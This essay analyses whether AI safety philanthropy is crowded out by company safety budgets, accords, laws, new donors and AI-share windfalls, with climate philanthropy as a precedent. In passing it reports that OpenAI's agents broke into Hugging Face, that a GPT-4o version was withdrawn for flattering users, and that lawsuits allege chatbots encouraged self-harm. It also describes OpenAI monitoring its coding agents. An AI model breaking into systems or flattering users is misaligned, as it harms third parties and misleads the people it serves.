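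In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team and folded it into its other research. A few days later, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it had never received, or come close to receiving, the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1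 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to a 2026 summary by Tech Brew.

It is hard to say how badly OpenAI broke the pledge. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never settled whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The pledge also covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's total was growing fast. If it tripled in the team's ten months, 5 percent of the old amount would have been 1.7 percent of the new one, which is within the range the New Yorker reported. So OpenAI might have kept its promise on the least generous reading, although the refused requests suggest that nobody was trying to meet even that. In a later letter about its safety practices, OpenAI described the 20 percent as a commitment to AI safety, without tying it to the Superalignment team.

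No company has since made a comparable promise. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it has several safety research teams under two leaders, Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese. Their work includes studying dangerous capabilities, testing whether a model's written reasoning shows what it is really doing, and using AI to automate alignment research. OpenAI's count of safety papers fell only from 12 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, so the work continued after the loss of the team. But an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," when the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety.

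A former researcher told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left by August 2024. Several of them, including Leike, moved to Anthropic, so the field kept much of their labour. A donor could not easily have replaced the Superalignment team in 2024, because its researchers were already employed and its computing power was too expensive to buy.

### Why companies pay for safety

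AI companies pay for safety because customers want products that behave as intended, because scandals and lawsuits are expensive, and because some laws require it. Slower AI progress would affect each of these motives differently.

How much safety customers need depends mainly on what the AI can do. A chatbot that flatters people is embarrassing, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 for doing so, but an agent that can change a customer's code or move money can do much more damage. OpenAI now uses one of its strongest models to read everything its standard internal coding agents do, including their reasoning, and alert staff to suspicious actions. The cost of this monitoring rises with the number of agents, whether they arrive in 2027 or 2045.

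Companies can also take over funding a whole area of research from donors when their products need it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research. It then turned out to make chatbots pleasant to use, and companies have paid for it ever since.

Advances in capability also lead to scandals, and companies can respond to them within weeks. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it announced new security measures, according to Fortune. If training takes half of a $10 billion annual computing budget, two weeks of training cost about $190 million, more than a year's spending on the grants and programmes in the dataset. The true cost of the pause was presumably lower, because a company can use idle training chips for other work. Donors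 have no way to buy a pause like this.

Lawsuits will take longer to affect safety spending. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death cases against AI companies, alleging that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm. Such cases can take years. A clear precedent on who pays when an AI system causes harm would change budgets throughout the industry, and courts might set one by 2035 but are very unlikely to by the end of 2027. For now, the lawsuits mostly push companies to protect current users, and donors worried about losing control of AI would have funded little of that work. OpenAI, for example, has added mental health tests to its checks before each launch and offered $2 million for outside research on mental health, which drew more than 1,000 applications.

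Competition works against all these motives. Fortune (2026) describes how pressure from rivals had already affected safety at Anthropic and OpenAI. The effect is clearest in companies' pledges to pause development. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In its 2026 policy, it promises to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind said in the first version of its policy that it "would put on hold" a model it couldn't make safe. In the second version it said it might do so, and later versions omit the point. Meta changed the instruction at its highest risk level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

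These changes came while capability was rising quickly, so as their models improve, companies spend more on safety work that helps sell the models and less on work that would delay them. A longer race with more competitors could make this worse, though a company with a secure lead might spend more generously on safety.

### What accords and laws require

Legal requirements depend most on the calendar, because legislators have to write them and then give companies time to comply. Voluntary agreements move faster.

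On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX had bought in February (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

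In December the companies agreed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline would not be breaking the law.

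The promise of internal teams will add little at the companies that already have them. It could matter more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The auditors are more likely to bring new money, some of which could go to groups that donors now support. Audit prices aren't public, but if each of the six companies pays $5 million a year, the total is $30 million. With a substitutability of 0.3, this would replace $9 million of donor money and lower the value of a donor's next dollar by 6 percent, on the same assumptions as the British and American estimates. At $20 million per company, its value would fall by 21 percent.

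A deadline three months after the signing leaves little time to build a profession of AI auditors. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known independent evaluators, had about 50 technical staff between them in the 2025 count. The companies will have to compete for people like these or hire general auditing firms that know less about AI. Like Britain's institute, the companies may draw staff away from donor-funded nonprofits.

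An Illinois law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. On a short timeline, the audits would start too late to affect the years before the critical period. On a medium timeline, developers would undergo about eight rounds of audits by the end of 2035, and there would be time for other states to copy the law or for Congress to override it. The law also requires a channel for employees to report catastrophic risks anonymously, as California's SB 53 already does. Such a channel costs a company almost nothing and may help outside critics more than a large research budget would.

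### What donors can't buy, and what companies won't

Companies have access to their own unreleased models and enough computing power to run experiments on them, neither of which donors can easily pay for. But they have little reason to fund criticism of themselves, work that would slow them down, or research with no use in a product. Most of their safety money therefore goes either to work that donors couldn't fund as effectively or to different goals from those of donors.

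The money they give to outsiders comes closest to an ordinary grant. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI's contribution to Britain's Alignment Project. Anthropic and OpenAI also give researchers free use of their models, typically up to $1,000 worth. The institute found no safety grant programme at Meta, xAI or the other four companies. The known grants are small beside what the companies spend on their own staff. (The OpenAI Foundation's much larger promises are philanthropy, and the next section covers them.)

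Companies also help donors by supplying mentors. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supervise students at MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers that early donors have funded. These mentors make a grant to MATS more valuable. But if most graduates then take jobs at the same companies, the donor has paid for training that the employers might have paid for themselves.

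Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside an AI model, such as whether it is planning to deceive someone. Of the three kinds of work considered here, this is the one where company spending could most easily substitute for donations. All three leading companies do it and publish much of it, and it can help them debug products. The dataset of grants understates donors' spending on interpretability, so it isn't good evidence that they have left the subject to companies. It contains only about $1 million for interpretability, but Open Philanthropy gave $2.6 million to one such project in 2023.

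Suppose a company's dollar achieves 60 percent as much as a donor's, and companies spend twice as much as donors on a short timeline. How much more they spend on a long timeline depends on how fast they react. Companies react faster than governments, and with a two-year delay they spend 1.8 times as much on the long timeline as on the short one in the lag model. If h is 1, the crowding ratio is 0.70. This crowding is fairly mild because companies also crowd interpretability on the short timeline.

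However, published findings accumulate, and companies would spend about 11 times as much in total on the slow path before reaching the critical capability. If findings never went out of date and donors' own total stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 0.16. In practice, some findings go out of date and companies' priorities change. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of more practical methods. A donor who thinks the ambitious version is still worth trying now has less competition, and can pursue it on models that anyone can download.

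A company can test its own models thoroughly, but an independent evaluation has to come from outsiders. The company can pay them or give them access, and how useful their evaluation is depends on the terms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and that it has the final say over what appears in its own safety documents. METR did publish its findings on one OpenAI model, and said the company's review hadn't changed its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of what evaluators find. OpenAI also finished its outside tests only after many of its teams were using the model, which is late if the main danger comes from AI doing research inside the company.

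The company's contribution here mostly complements a donor's money, because the public gains nothing unless there is both access and an independent evaluator to use it. Substitutability might be 0.15, which in the same example gives a crowding ratio of 0.84. The accord could raise substitutability if its auditors publish what they find. If the auditors report only to the companies that pay them, independent evaluators will still need donors and may be able to use the audits to argue for better access.

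**Policy advocacy.** AI companies spend heavily on politics, but rarely to promote the policies safety donors want. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support an option to slow or pause AI development. However, several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered to stop first. Companies have an interest in rules that bind their competitors equally, so some of their lobbying may help safety advocates.

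Much of the AI industry's political spending opposes safety advocates. In the crude model of political influence used earlier, the safety side spent $10 million against the industry's $100 million, and an extra $1 million raised its share by 0.8 percentage points. If a richer industry spent $1 billion, the same gift would add only 0.1 points. A long timeline could therefore make advocacy grants much less valuable even if no company crowded them out. Donors could avoid some of this loss by funding advocacy for laws early, before the industry has that much to spend.

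Companies do little in some other areas of AI safety, and few people work in them. The 2025 count lists eight people at active organisations, none of them a company, devoted to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised AI would reason and choose. It also lists five people at a group that supports AI whistleblowers, and one at AI Lab Watch, which tracked whether companies kept their safety promises. Company safety budgets could grow tenfold by 2045 without funding any of this work, so its donors would face hardly any competition from companies.

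## New philanthropic money

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI gave away $7.6 million in 2024. In 2026 it has been approving that much about every two days. The early safety donors are also giving far more than they did a year ago, and Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged amounts that would far exceed both. A private donor can fund exactly what another private donor would have funded, so the new donors could crowd out the early ones more than any government budget could. The extent depends on how much of the new money goes to safety and whether anyone can spend it in time.

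### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. After it set up a company in 2019, the charitable side nearly closed down. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's yearly expenses dropped from $51 million to $3.3 million. A restructuring in October 2025 reversed this. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26 percent, then valued at $130 billion. It committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but gave no deadline.

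Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the latest tax filing of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The foundation's assets were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, including about $27 billion of rights to further shares. It gave away only $41 million that year, nearly all of it in one round of grants to community groups.

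The OpenAI Foundation's chair, Taylor, promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion over the following year (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a report that the foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million. A billion dollars is 0.6 percent of its assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be over $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation.

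Most of the grants the OpenAI Foundation has announced are unrelated to AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes its largest science programme, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will use AI in social services, the arts and local journalism.

| Programme | Grants, $ million |
|---|---|
| Public datasets for the life sciences | over 125 |
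| First life sciences grants, including Alzheimer's disease | 100 |
| AI resilience | over 130 |
| Community nonprofits, 2026 | about 60 |

These come to about $415 million. The rest of the $1 billion presumably covers a programme on jobs and various smaller projects. One of those is a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities use AI in public services.

Any money for AI safety is in the resilience line. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, who heads that programme, divides it into four areas: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's effect on young people, and "AI model safety", which means keeping AI systems truthful, reliable and under human control. Zaremba doesn't say how much of the $130 million each area will get. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, or 3 percent of what the foundation has approved.

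The essay also doesn't name any recipients. On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation's home page still directed readers to it for the latest on the programme. The only safety group found among grantees, the Center for AI Safety, dates from before the expansion. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, an entry in a funder database, lists it as a grantee of OpenAI's nonprofit in both 2024 and 2025, when a typical grant was about $110,000.

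The model safety work, as Taylor describes it, covers independent testing, industry standards and basic research, which is close to what early donors fund. Substitutability might be 0.7. It is below 1 mainly because the foundation controls OpenAI and holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, so a group that wants its criticism of OpenAI's models to be believed needs another funder.

The share for model safety could be large or small. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the foundation now considers this "only one part of the puzzle". But in September Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board, which gives safety research at least one informed advocate there. He is one of the best-known alignment researchers and started the organisation from which METR grew.

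A long timeline would make the difference for the $25 billion, which covers only resilience and life sciences. Resilience has received 37 percent of the grants announced in those two areas so far. A quarter of that share, for model safety, would be 9 percent of the $25 billion, or $2.3 billion. Over ten years, this would be $230 million a year. By the end of 2027, the foundation might have spent only about $60 million on model safety. These figures are rough extrapolations from three announcements, but the foundation fits the argument better than the American government does because it has the money, has said what it will fund, and needs years to pay it out.

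### The early donors in 2026

The early donors are also increasing their giving. A survey of AI safety funders, posted in July 2026, found that giving would be much higher in 2026 than in 2025. Coefficient Giving was more than doubling its donations. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between AI systems, was more than tripling its donations. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, seemed to have already tripled its giving.

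| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | For AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | just over $1 billion | on track for $2 billion | perhaps $400 million |
| Longview | over $60 million | $177 million by June | $177–354 million |
| Macroscopic | under a third of 2026 | up to $100 million | perhaps $50 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million | about $30 million |

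Coefficient's total is a poor guide to its AI spending. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts it on track for $2 billion in 2026. But in July it announced that $1 billion of its 2026 money would go to GiveWell's recommendations in global health. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, no more than it spent on all causes in 2025. If its AI safety grants have doubled, they have taken a larger share of that remainder. The $400 million in the table is a guess based on the survey, where Coefficient is by far the largest funder, ahead of Longview.

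The survey gets its 2026 figure for Longview, $354 million, by doubling the growth from the first half of the year. At the end of last year, Longview's website gave a total of $89 million for AI work since 2018, and by June the total was $266 million. That increase could easily have come from two or three very large gifts, or from a change in what Longview counts, and neither would repeat in the second half of the year.

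The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn's main philanthropic vehicle, is the exception. It has given $30–40 million a year for some time and doesn't plan to increase that amount. Of the $34 million it allocated in 2025, about $29 million went to AI.

The last column adds up to between $650 million and $850 million, with some double counting because these funders also give through one another. A rough total of $700 million is about five times the $134 million a year used in the estimates for Britain and the United States, so those estimates overstate the effects for a donor giving now. With the larger total, Britain's October package lowers the value of the next dollar by 3 percent instead of 14, and a $100 million budget for the American testing centre would lower it by 4 percent instead of 17.

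The OpenAI Foundation's effect looks modest on this base too. With a substitutability of 0.7 and h at 1, $33 million a year for model safety lowers the value of a donor's next dollar by 3 percent. At $230 million a year, it would fall by 19 percent.

So far, then, most of the crowding has come from the early donors themselves. This happened before 2027, while AI was advancing about as fast as anyone expected, so it raises spending on both the short and long timelines and pushes the crowding ratio toward 1. In the first worked example, with s at 0.3, the ratio was 0.33. If the early donors spend 5 units instead of 1 on each timeline, and nothing else changes, the ratio rises to 5.3 ÷ 8, or 0.66.

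### Have new donors joined?

The same survey found that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Even after AI became famous, little safety money was coming from people persuaded by its fame, which is some evidence against the crowding argument.

In October 2025, ten general foundations announced Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. Its members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. Their arrival fits the prediction in step 3 of the argument, and $100 million a year would once have transformed the field.

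However, the coalition set out to fund work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security, so that ordinary people have a say in how AI develops. Only the security work overlaps much with what safety donors fund, and the other areas concern AI's effects on society today. If a tenth of the money goes to work a safety donor would fund, Humanity AI is equivalent to $10 million a year of safety funding and lowers the value of the next dollar by just over 1 percent. Some of the money may also help safety donors indirectly, since people who pay attention to AI are easier to interest in regulating it.

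General foundations have put money directly into technical safety at least once. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund set up in late 2023 by four AI companies with the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. The fund totals just over $10 million from all eight backers, so while Packard and McGovern may have been persuaded, they haven't given much.

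Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is a more substantial funder. It launched a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety and has since held another funding round. Its larger AI portfolio supports using and advancing the technology, much like the American government's.

A grantee's account of its funding gives the same impression. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the main sources of the money the research group raised in 2025: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. FAR.AI had a strong record and a good year of fundraising, but it found no large new donor to ask.

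Little has changed since July. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for the company's own software, for safety research on models that anyone can download. The credits would cover some of a small project's computing costs. Anthropic's new fund is much larger, but its stated purposes are different.

The survey may still understate giving by new donors, because it lists funders by name and new donors often give through established funders. Longview, for example, mostly directs other people's money, and some of the donors behind its $177 million may have been thinking about AI for only a year or two. Cari Tuna, Moskovitz's wife and co-founder of Coefficient, told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that over $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025 came from other donors. It is unclear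 how much of that was for AI safety, because Coefficient also funds vaccines and farm animal welfare.

New donors who follow Longview's advice would crowd out early donors heavily, because they would fund what Longview's existing clients would have funded. Substitutability is therefore close to 1. Humanity AI's foundations have their own programmes and preferences, so their funding overlaps less with that of early donors. As a result, $10 million from a Longview client could take up as many of an early donor's opportunities as a full year of Humanity AI funding.

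### Fortunes that depend on AI companies

Shares in AI companies are the largest potential source of new money. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts its valuation at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half the staff take part in a donation-matching scheme, and that the company used to add three dollars for every dollar an early employee gave.

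Anthropic itself has pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. The shares are worth $75 billion at the listing price, but the fund may do little for AI safety. The company says its safety research will continue in-house and the fund is for other kinds of giving. Its main example is helping people whose work AI disrupts. The fund also won't use its shares for lobbying or political donations, so donors who pay for AI policy advocacy have no reason to expect competition from it.

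The founders and staff are harder to predict. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion of philanthropic assets. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that spending a tenth of this each year would come to around $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger said Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much of the money it will receive, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

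Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that the new donors will behave like other rich people and pay out closer to the minimum. Their interests also vary. A campaign against factory farming raised $2.3 million after its organisers began holding dinners for employees at AI companies, and Fortune (2026) reports that donors claimed its first $250,000 of matching money in under two days.

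Even a small share for AI safety would be a lot of money. The table assumes that each of these dollars fully substitutes for a dollar from an early donor, that the field otherwise spends $700 million a year, and that h is 1.

| Share going to AI safety | Fall in value of the next dollar if donors pay out 5% a year | If they pay out 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 21% |
| 2% | 35% | 51% |
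| 5% | 57% | 73% |

The donors' links to effective altruism suggest a share of at least 2 percent, and possibly far more. These effects are the largest of any new money considered so far and could arrive within two or three years.

In the crowding argument, slower AI progress leads to more outside spending. For this source of money, it may lead to less, because the wealth exists as a result of rapid AI progress. Governments become richer donors over time, whereas AI companies become more valuable as their products improve. If Anthropic is worth $5 trillion by the end of 2027, the timeline is probably short. On a slow timeline, the same shares might be worth much less.

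On a short timeline, the problem is the delay between owning shares and paying researchers. Employees usually can't sell for about six months after a listing, which for Anthropic would mean until May 2027. Coefficient aims to decide on applications for training programmes and similar work within three months, so a grant funded by those sales might arrive in August. FAR.AI gave itself a year to double its research staff, with the money already committed. Someone hired on that schedule would be fully at work in the summer of 2028, after the short timeline has ended.

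These delays support Forethought's warning about money that can't be spent in time, and they make a donation's value depend on the month it arrives. Money that reaches a good organisation in January 2027 can still pay for a year's work, but someone who gives in November is competing with donors spending the proceeds of the listing to fund the few projects that can start immediately. Computing power is the main thing donors could still buy late.

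The windfall may also cause crowding among donors before it arrives. Anyone who expects Anthropic's staff to fund AI safety in 2028 has good reason to spend their own money now. Nonprofits are preparing to expand because they expect the same funding. Some of the increase in giving in 2026 may be a response to the expected windfall, and gifts of shares made before the listing may explain part of Longview's jump.

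### If AI shares fall

Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The main example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The example doesn't quite fit, because most of Coefficient's money comes from a Facebook fortune, but it will fit better if donors from Anthropic become the main funders.

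The field has faced a similar loss before, when the fortune of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried vanished within days in 2022. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) compares the expected windfall with that episode. A fall in AI shares would probably be slower and less complete. But if AI progress stalled and Anthropic lost 80 percent of its value, the founders' pledges would shrink by the same proportion, and the OpenAI Foundation would have much less to give just as governments were losing interest.

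Donors can respond by holding different assets. Suppose fast progress and a slump are equally likely, and a dollar does half a unit of good with fast progress, when the field is crowded, and two units in a slump. A donor's $1 million of AI shares would be worth $3 million with fast progress and $0.4 million in a slump. The shares would then do 1.5 million or 0.8 million units of good, an average of 1.15 million. A million dollars in cash would average 1.25 million. The shares do less good on average than the cash, despite an expected value of $1.7 million, because they are worth most when a dollar does the least good.

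The numbers are invented, and a donor who expects AI shares to grow tenfold should keep those shares. But the example shows why an early donor with money outside AI, such as Moskovitz, has an advantage over the newcomers.

Shareholders may also avoid grants that would lower the value of their shares. Tallinn, whose stated priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, was an early investor in Anthropic and funds such work anyway. It would be surprising if most employees with shares did the same. Advocacy for slowing AI down might therefore attract few new donors, however rich AI companies' shareholders become.

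### How much the field can absorb

Most of these effects depend on how much money the field can absorb, and it isn't clear that it can spend even its present money well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted roughly 600 technical safety staff worldwide. If a nonprofit researcher costs $400,000 a year with overheads and computing, which is a guess, 2 percent of Ransohoff's windfall, spent at a tenth a year, would pay for another 1,850. FAR.AI planned to add about 15 in a year, so employing them all within a year would take more than 120 organisations growing at that pace.

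Distributing the new money would also require more people to choose grants. According to the July survey, Coefficient has about 30 people making AI safety grants, Longview about 13 and Macroscopic 8 in total. Coefficient and Macroscopic grant roughly $13 million per person per year. At that rate, distributing the extra $740 million would take about 57 more grantmakers, while the three organisations now have about 51 between them.

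Grantmakers can move money faster by making bigger grants. Redwood's $36 million grant was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all 89 of its grantees in 2025. But only a few organisations can use a grant that size, and every large funder already knows them, so crowding should be worst when extra money goes to them.

The funders' own difficulties suggest that they are short of people more than money:

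- Macroscopic doesn't respond to most of the proposals it receives, and finds most of its grants through its own research.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes 100 to 200 small grants a year, has the equivalent of about one full-time employee. In April 2026 it was looking for new leaders and warned of delays.
- The OpenAI Foundation was still looking for an executive director when it promised to give away $1 billion.

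Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have also had a hard time keeping staff. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, an introduction to a debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, asks whether there are enough "talented operators" to absorb the windfall, and whether Silicon Valley is too obsessed with the idea of them. The second question is fair, because a funder who insists on exceptional founders will always find too few of them, and ordinary competent managers could run many of the projects that are waiting for one.

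The best reason to think a long timeline might not be crowded is that the field's capacity to use money grows with time. If the number of good projects and the amount of money both double, the next dollar goes to a project of about the same quality as before. Suppose the field can absorb 25 percent more each year from 2027 to 2035, a sixfold increase. If philanthropic money grows at 10 percent a year and h is 1, the next dollar would be worth 2.8 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. If money also grows at 25 percent, the next dollar's value would stay the same, and if money grows at 40 percent, it would fall to 0.4 times its 2027 value. This calculation doesn't account for research becoming less valuable as the growing field answers many of the easier questions, so the true figures should be lower.

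Growth of 40 percent a year for eight years would multiply the money by 15. AI shares might grow that fast if AI kept advancing quickly, but then advanced AI would probably arrive before 2035. If progress is slow, growth of 10 to 25 percent a year seems more likely, though the OpenAI Foundation could increase its spending on model safety much faster because it is starting from $33 million.

Until the funds that make small grants are large and well staffed, a donor who can judge a small project personally has little competition from the new large donors. The Long-Term Future Fund gives between $5,000 and $200,000 at a time, and its delays came in a record year for the large funders. A student who needs $20,000 for a project may find money harder to get than an established laboratory that wants $20 million. Others have begun to fill the gap. Lightcone Commons, a new fund backed by Tallinn,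 Moskovitz and others, planned to give about $20 million in its first round, with four rounds a year. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, intends to make about $4 million of quick grants to individuals and new projects.

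## Climate philanthropy as a precedent

Governments and companies came late to climate change and now far outspend the foundations that started earlier. The Rockefeller and MacArthur foundations and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up the Energy Foundation in 1991 to make grants for renewable energy and efficiency. By 2024 the world was spending $2 trillion a year on limiting climate change or adapting to it. If time and outside money crowd out early donors, the effect should be visible in climate philanthropy by now.

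### Giving beside total spending

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Increase Support for Climate-Change Prevention* (2009) reports that foundations' yearly climate grants rose from $100 million in 2000 to $850 million in 2008. Most of the increase in the last year came from one gift. Osuri's *Charities Warm to Climate* gives slightly different totals for American foundations, $240 million in 2007 and $897 million in 2008, but the 2008 total includes $500 million from the Hewlett Foundation to a new organisation called ClimateWorks. Without that gift, it is about $400 million. Growth then slowed. The Chronicle's *Can Climate Change Be Stopped* reports that giving more than doubled between 2015 and 2020, to $1.9 billion, so it was still below $1 billion in 2015.

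ClimateWorks has since compiled worldwide figures going back to 2019. The table takes foundation giving up to 2023 from *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) and the 2024 figure from *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026). Total climate finance, which includes public and private spending on projects and products such as wind farms and electric cars, comes from *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026).

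| Year | Foundation giving, $ billion | Total climate finance, $ billion | Total finance per foundation dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.7 | 1,000 | $590 |
| 2020 | 2.3 | 1,021 | $440 |
| 2021 | 3.4 | 1,330 | $390 |
| 2022 | 4.2 | 1,627 | $390 |
| 2023 | 4.8 | 1,891 | $390 |
| 2024 | 6.0 | 2,008 | $330 |

The ratio in the last column fell, contrary to the crowding argument, because total finance doubled in five years while foundation giving rose three and a half times. Some of that rise may reflect better counting, since the 2020 estimate was revised from $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion as the data improved. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals together gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024. Including individuals would lower the last ratio to between $110 and $170.

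Most of the $2 trillion has little to do with what a donor would have funded. Households spent $333 billion of it, largely on electric cars and rooftop solar panels, and banks and other commercial investors invested $572 billion that they expect to get back. Grants are a fairer comparison. They came to about $70 billion in 2019 and $134 billion in 2024. That was $41 for each dollar from foundations in 2019 and $22 in 2024.

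Suppose a dollar of these grants does as much of a donor's work as 5 cents of the donor's own money, which was GiveWell's guess for government health money. Effective spending then rose from $5.2 billion in 2019 to $12.7 billion in 2024, and if h is 1, the next dollar in 2024 was worth 41 percent of its 2019 value. It would have been worth 62 percent if foundations had kept giving $1.7 billion while other grants grew, and 55 percent if other grants had stayed flat while foundation giving grew. On these assumptions, growth in climate donors' own giving reduced the value of their next dollar slightly more than growth in government grants did. The calculation ignores any growth in the number of good projects, so the true fall was probably smaller.

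AI safety is far less crowded than climate. In the dataset of grants and government programmes, governments provide about 80 cents for every philanthropic dollar. If that rose to $22 and nothing else changed, a donor's next dollar would lose about half its value at a substitutability of 0.05, and 84 percent at 0.3.

### A plan with a deadline

Hewlett and five other foundations paid for California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007), a plan for climate philanthropy. *Design to Win* drew on more than 150 experts and concluded that the world had to cut its yearly emissions in 2030 by 30 billion tonnes, about half of what it would otherwise emit. Existing technology could deliver 25 billion tonnes of that cut. Foundations were giving about $200 million a year for climate work, and the plan called for another $600 million, concentrated on the United States, the European Union, China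 and India. The plan's measures could prevent 11 billion tonnes of emissions.

If foundations had paid the extra $600 million every year from 2008 to 2030, they would have spent $13.8 billion, or only $1.25 for each tonne saved in 2030 alone. The plan's estimates of possible savings included measures costing up to $100 a tonne. The plan could therefore work only if governments, companies and consumers paid nearly all the cost, and the foundations' job was to get them to do it. Carbon caps, building codes and fuel standards were priorities because a small grant for advocacy might change what a whole economy spends.

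The plan also warned that "the battle could be lost in the next decade", because coal plants built in that time would lock in emissions. China was building the equivalent of two 500-megawatt coal plants a week, and each would run for more than fifty years.

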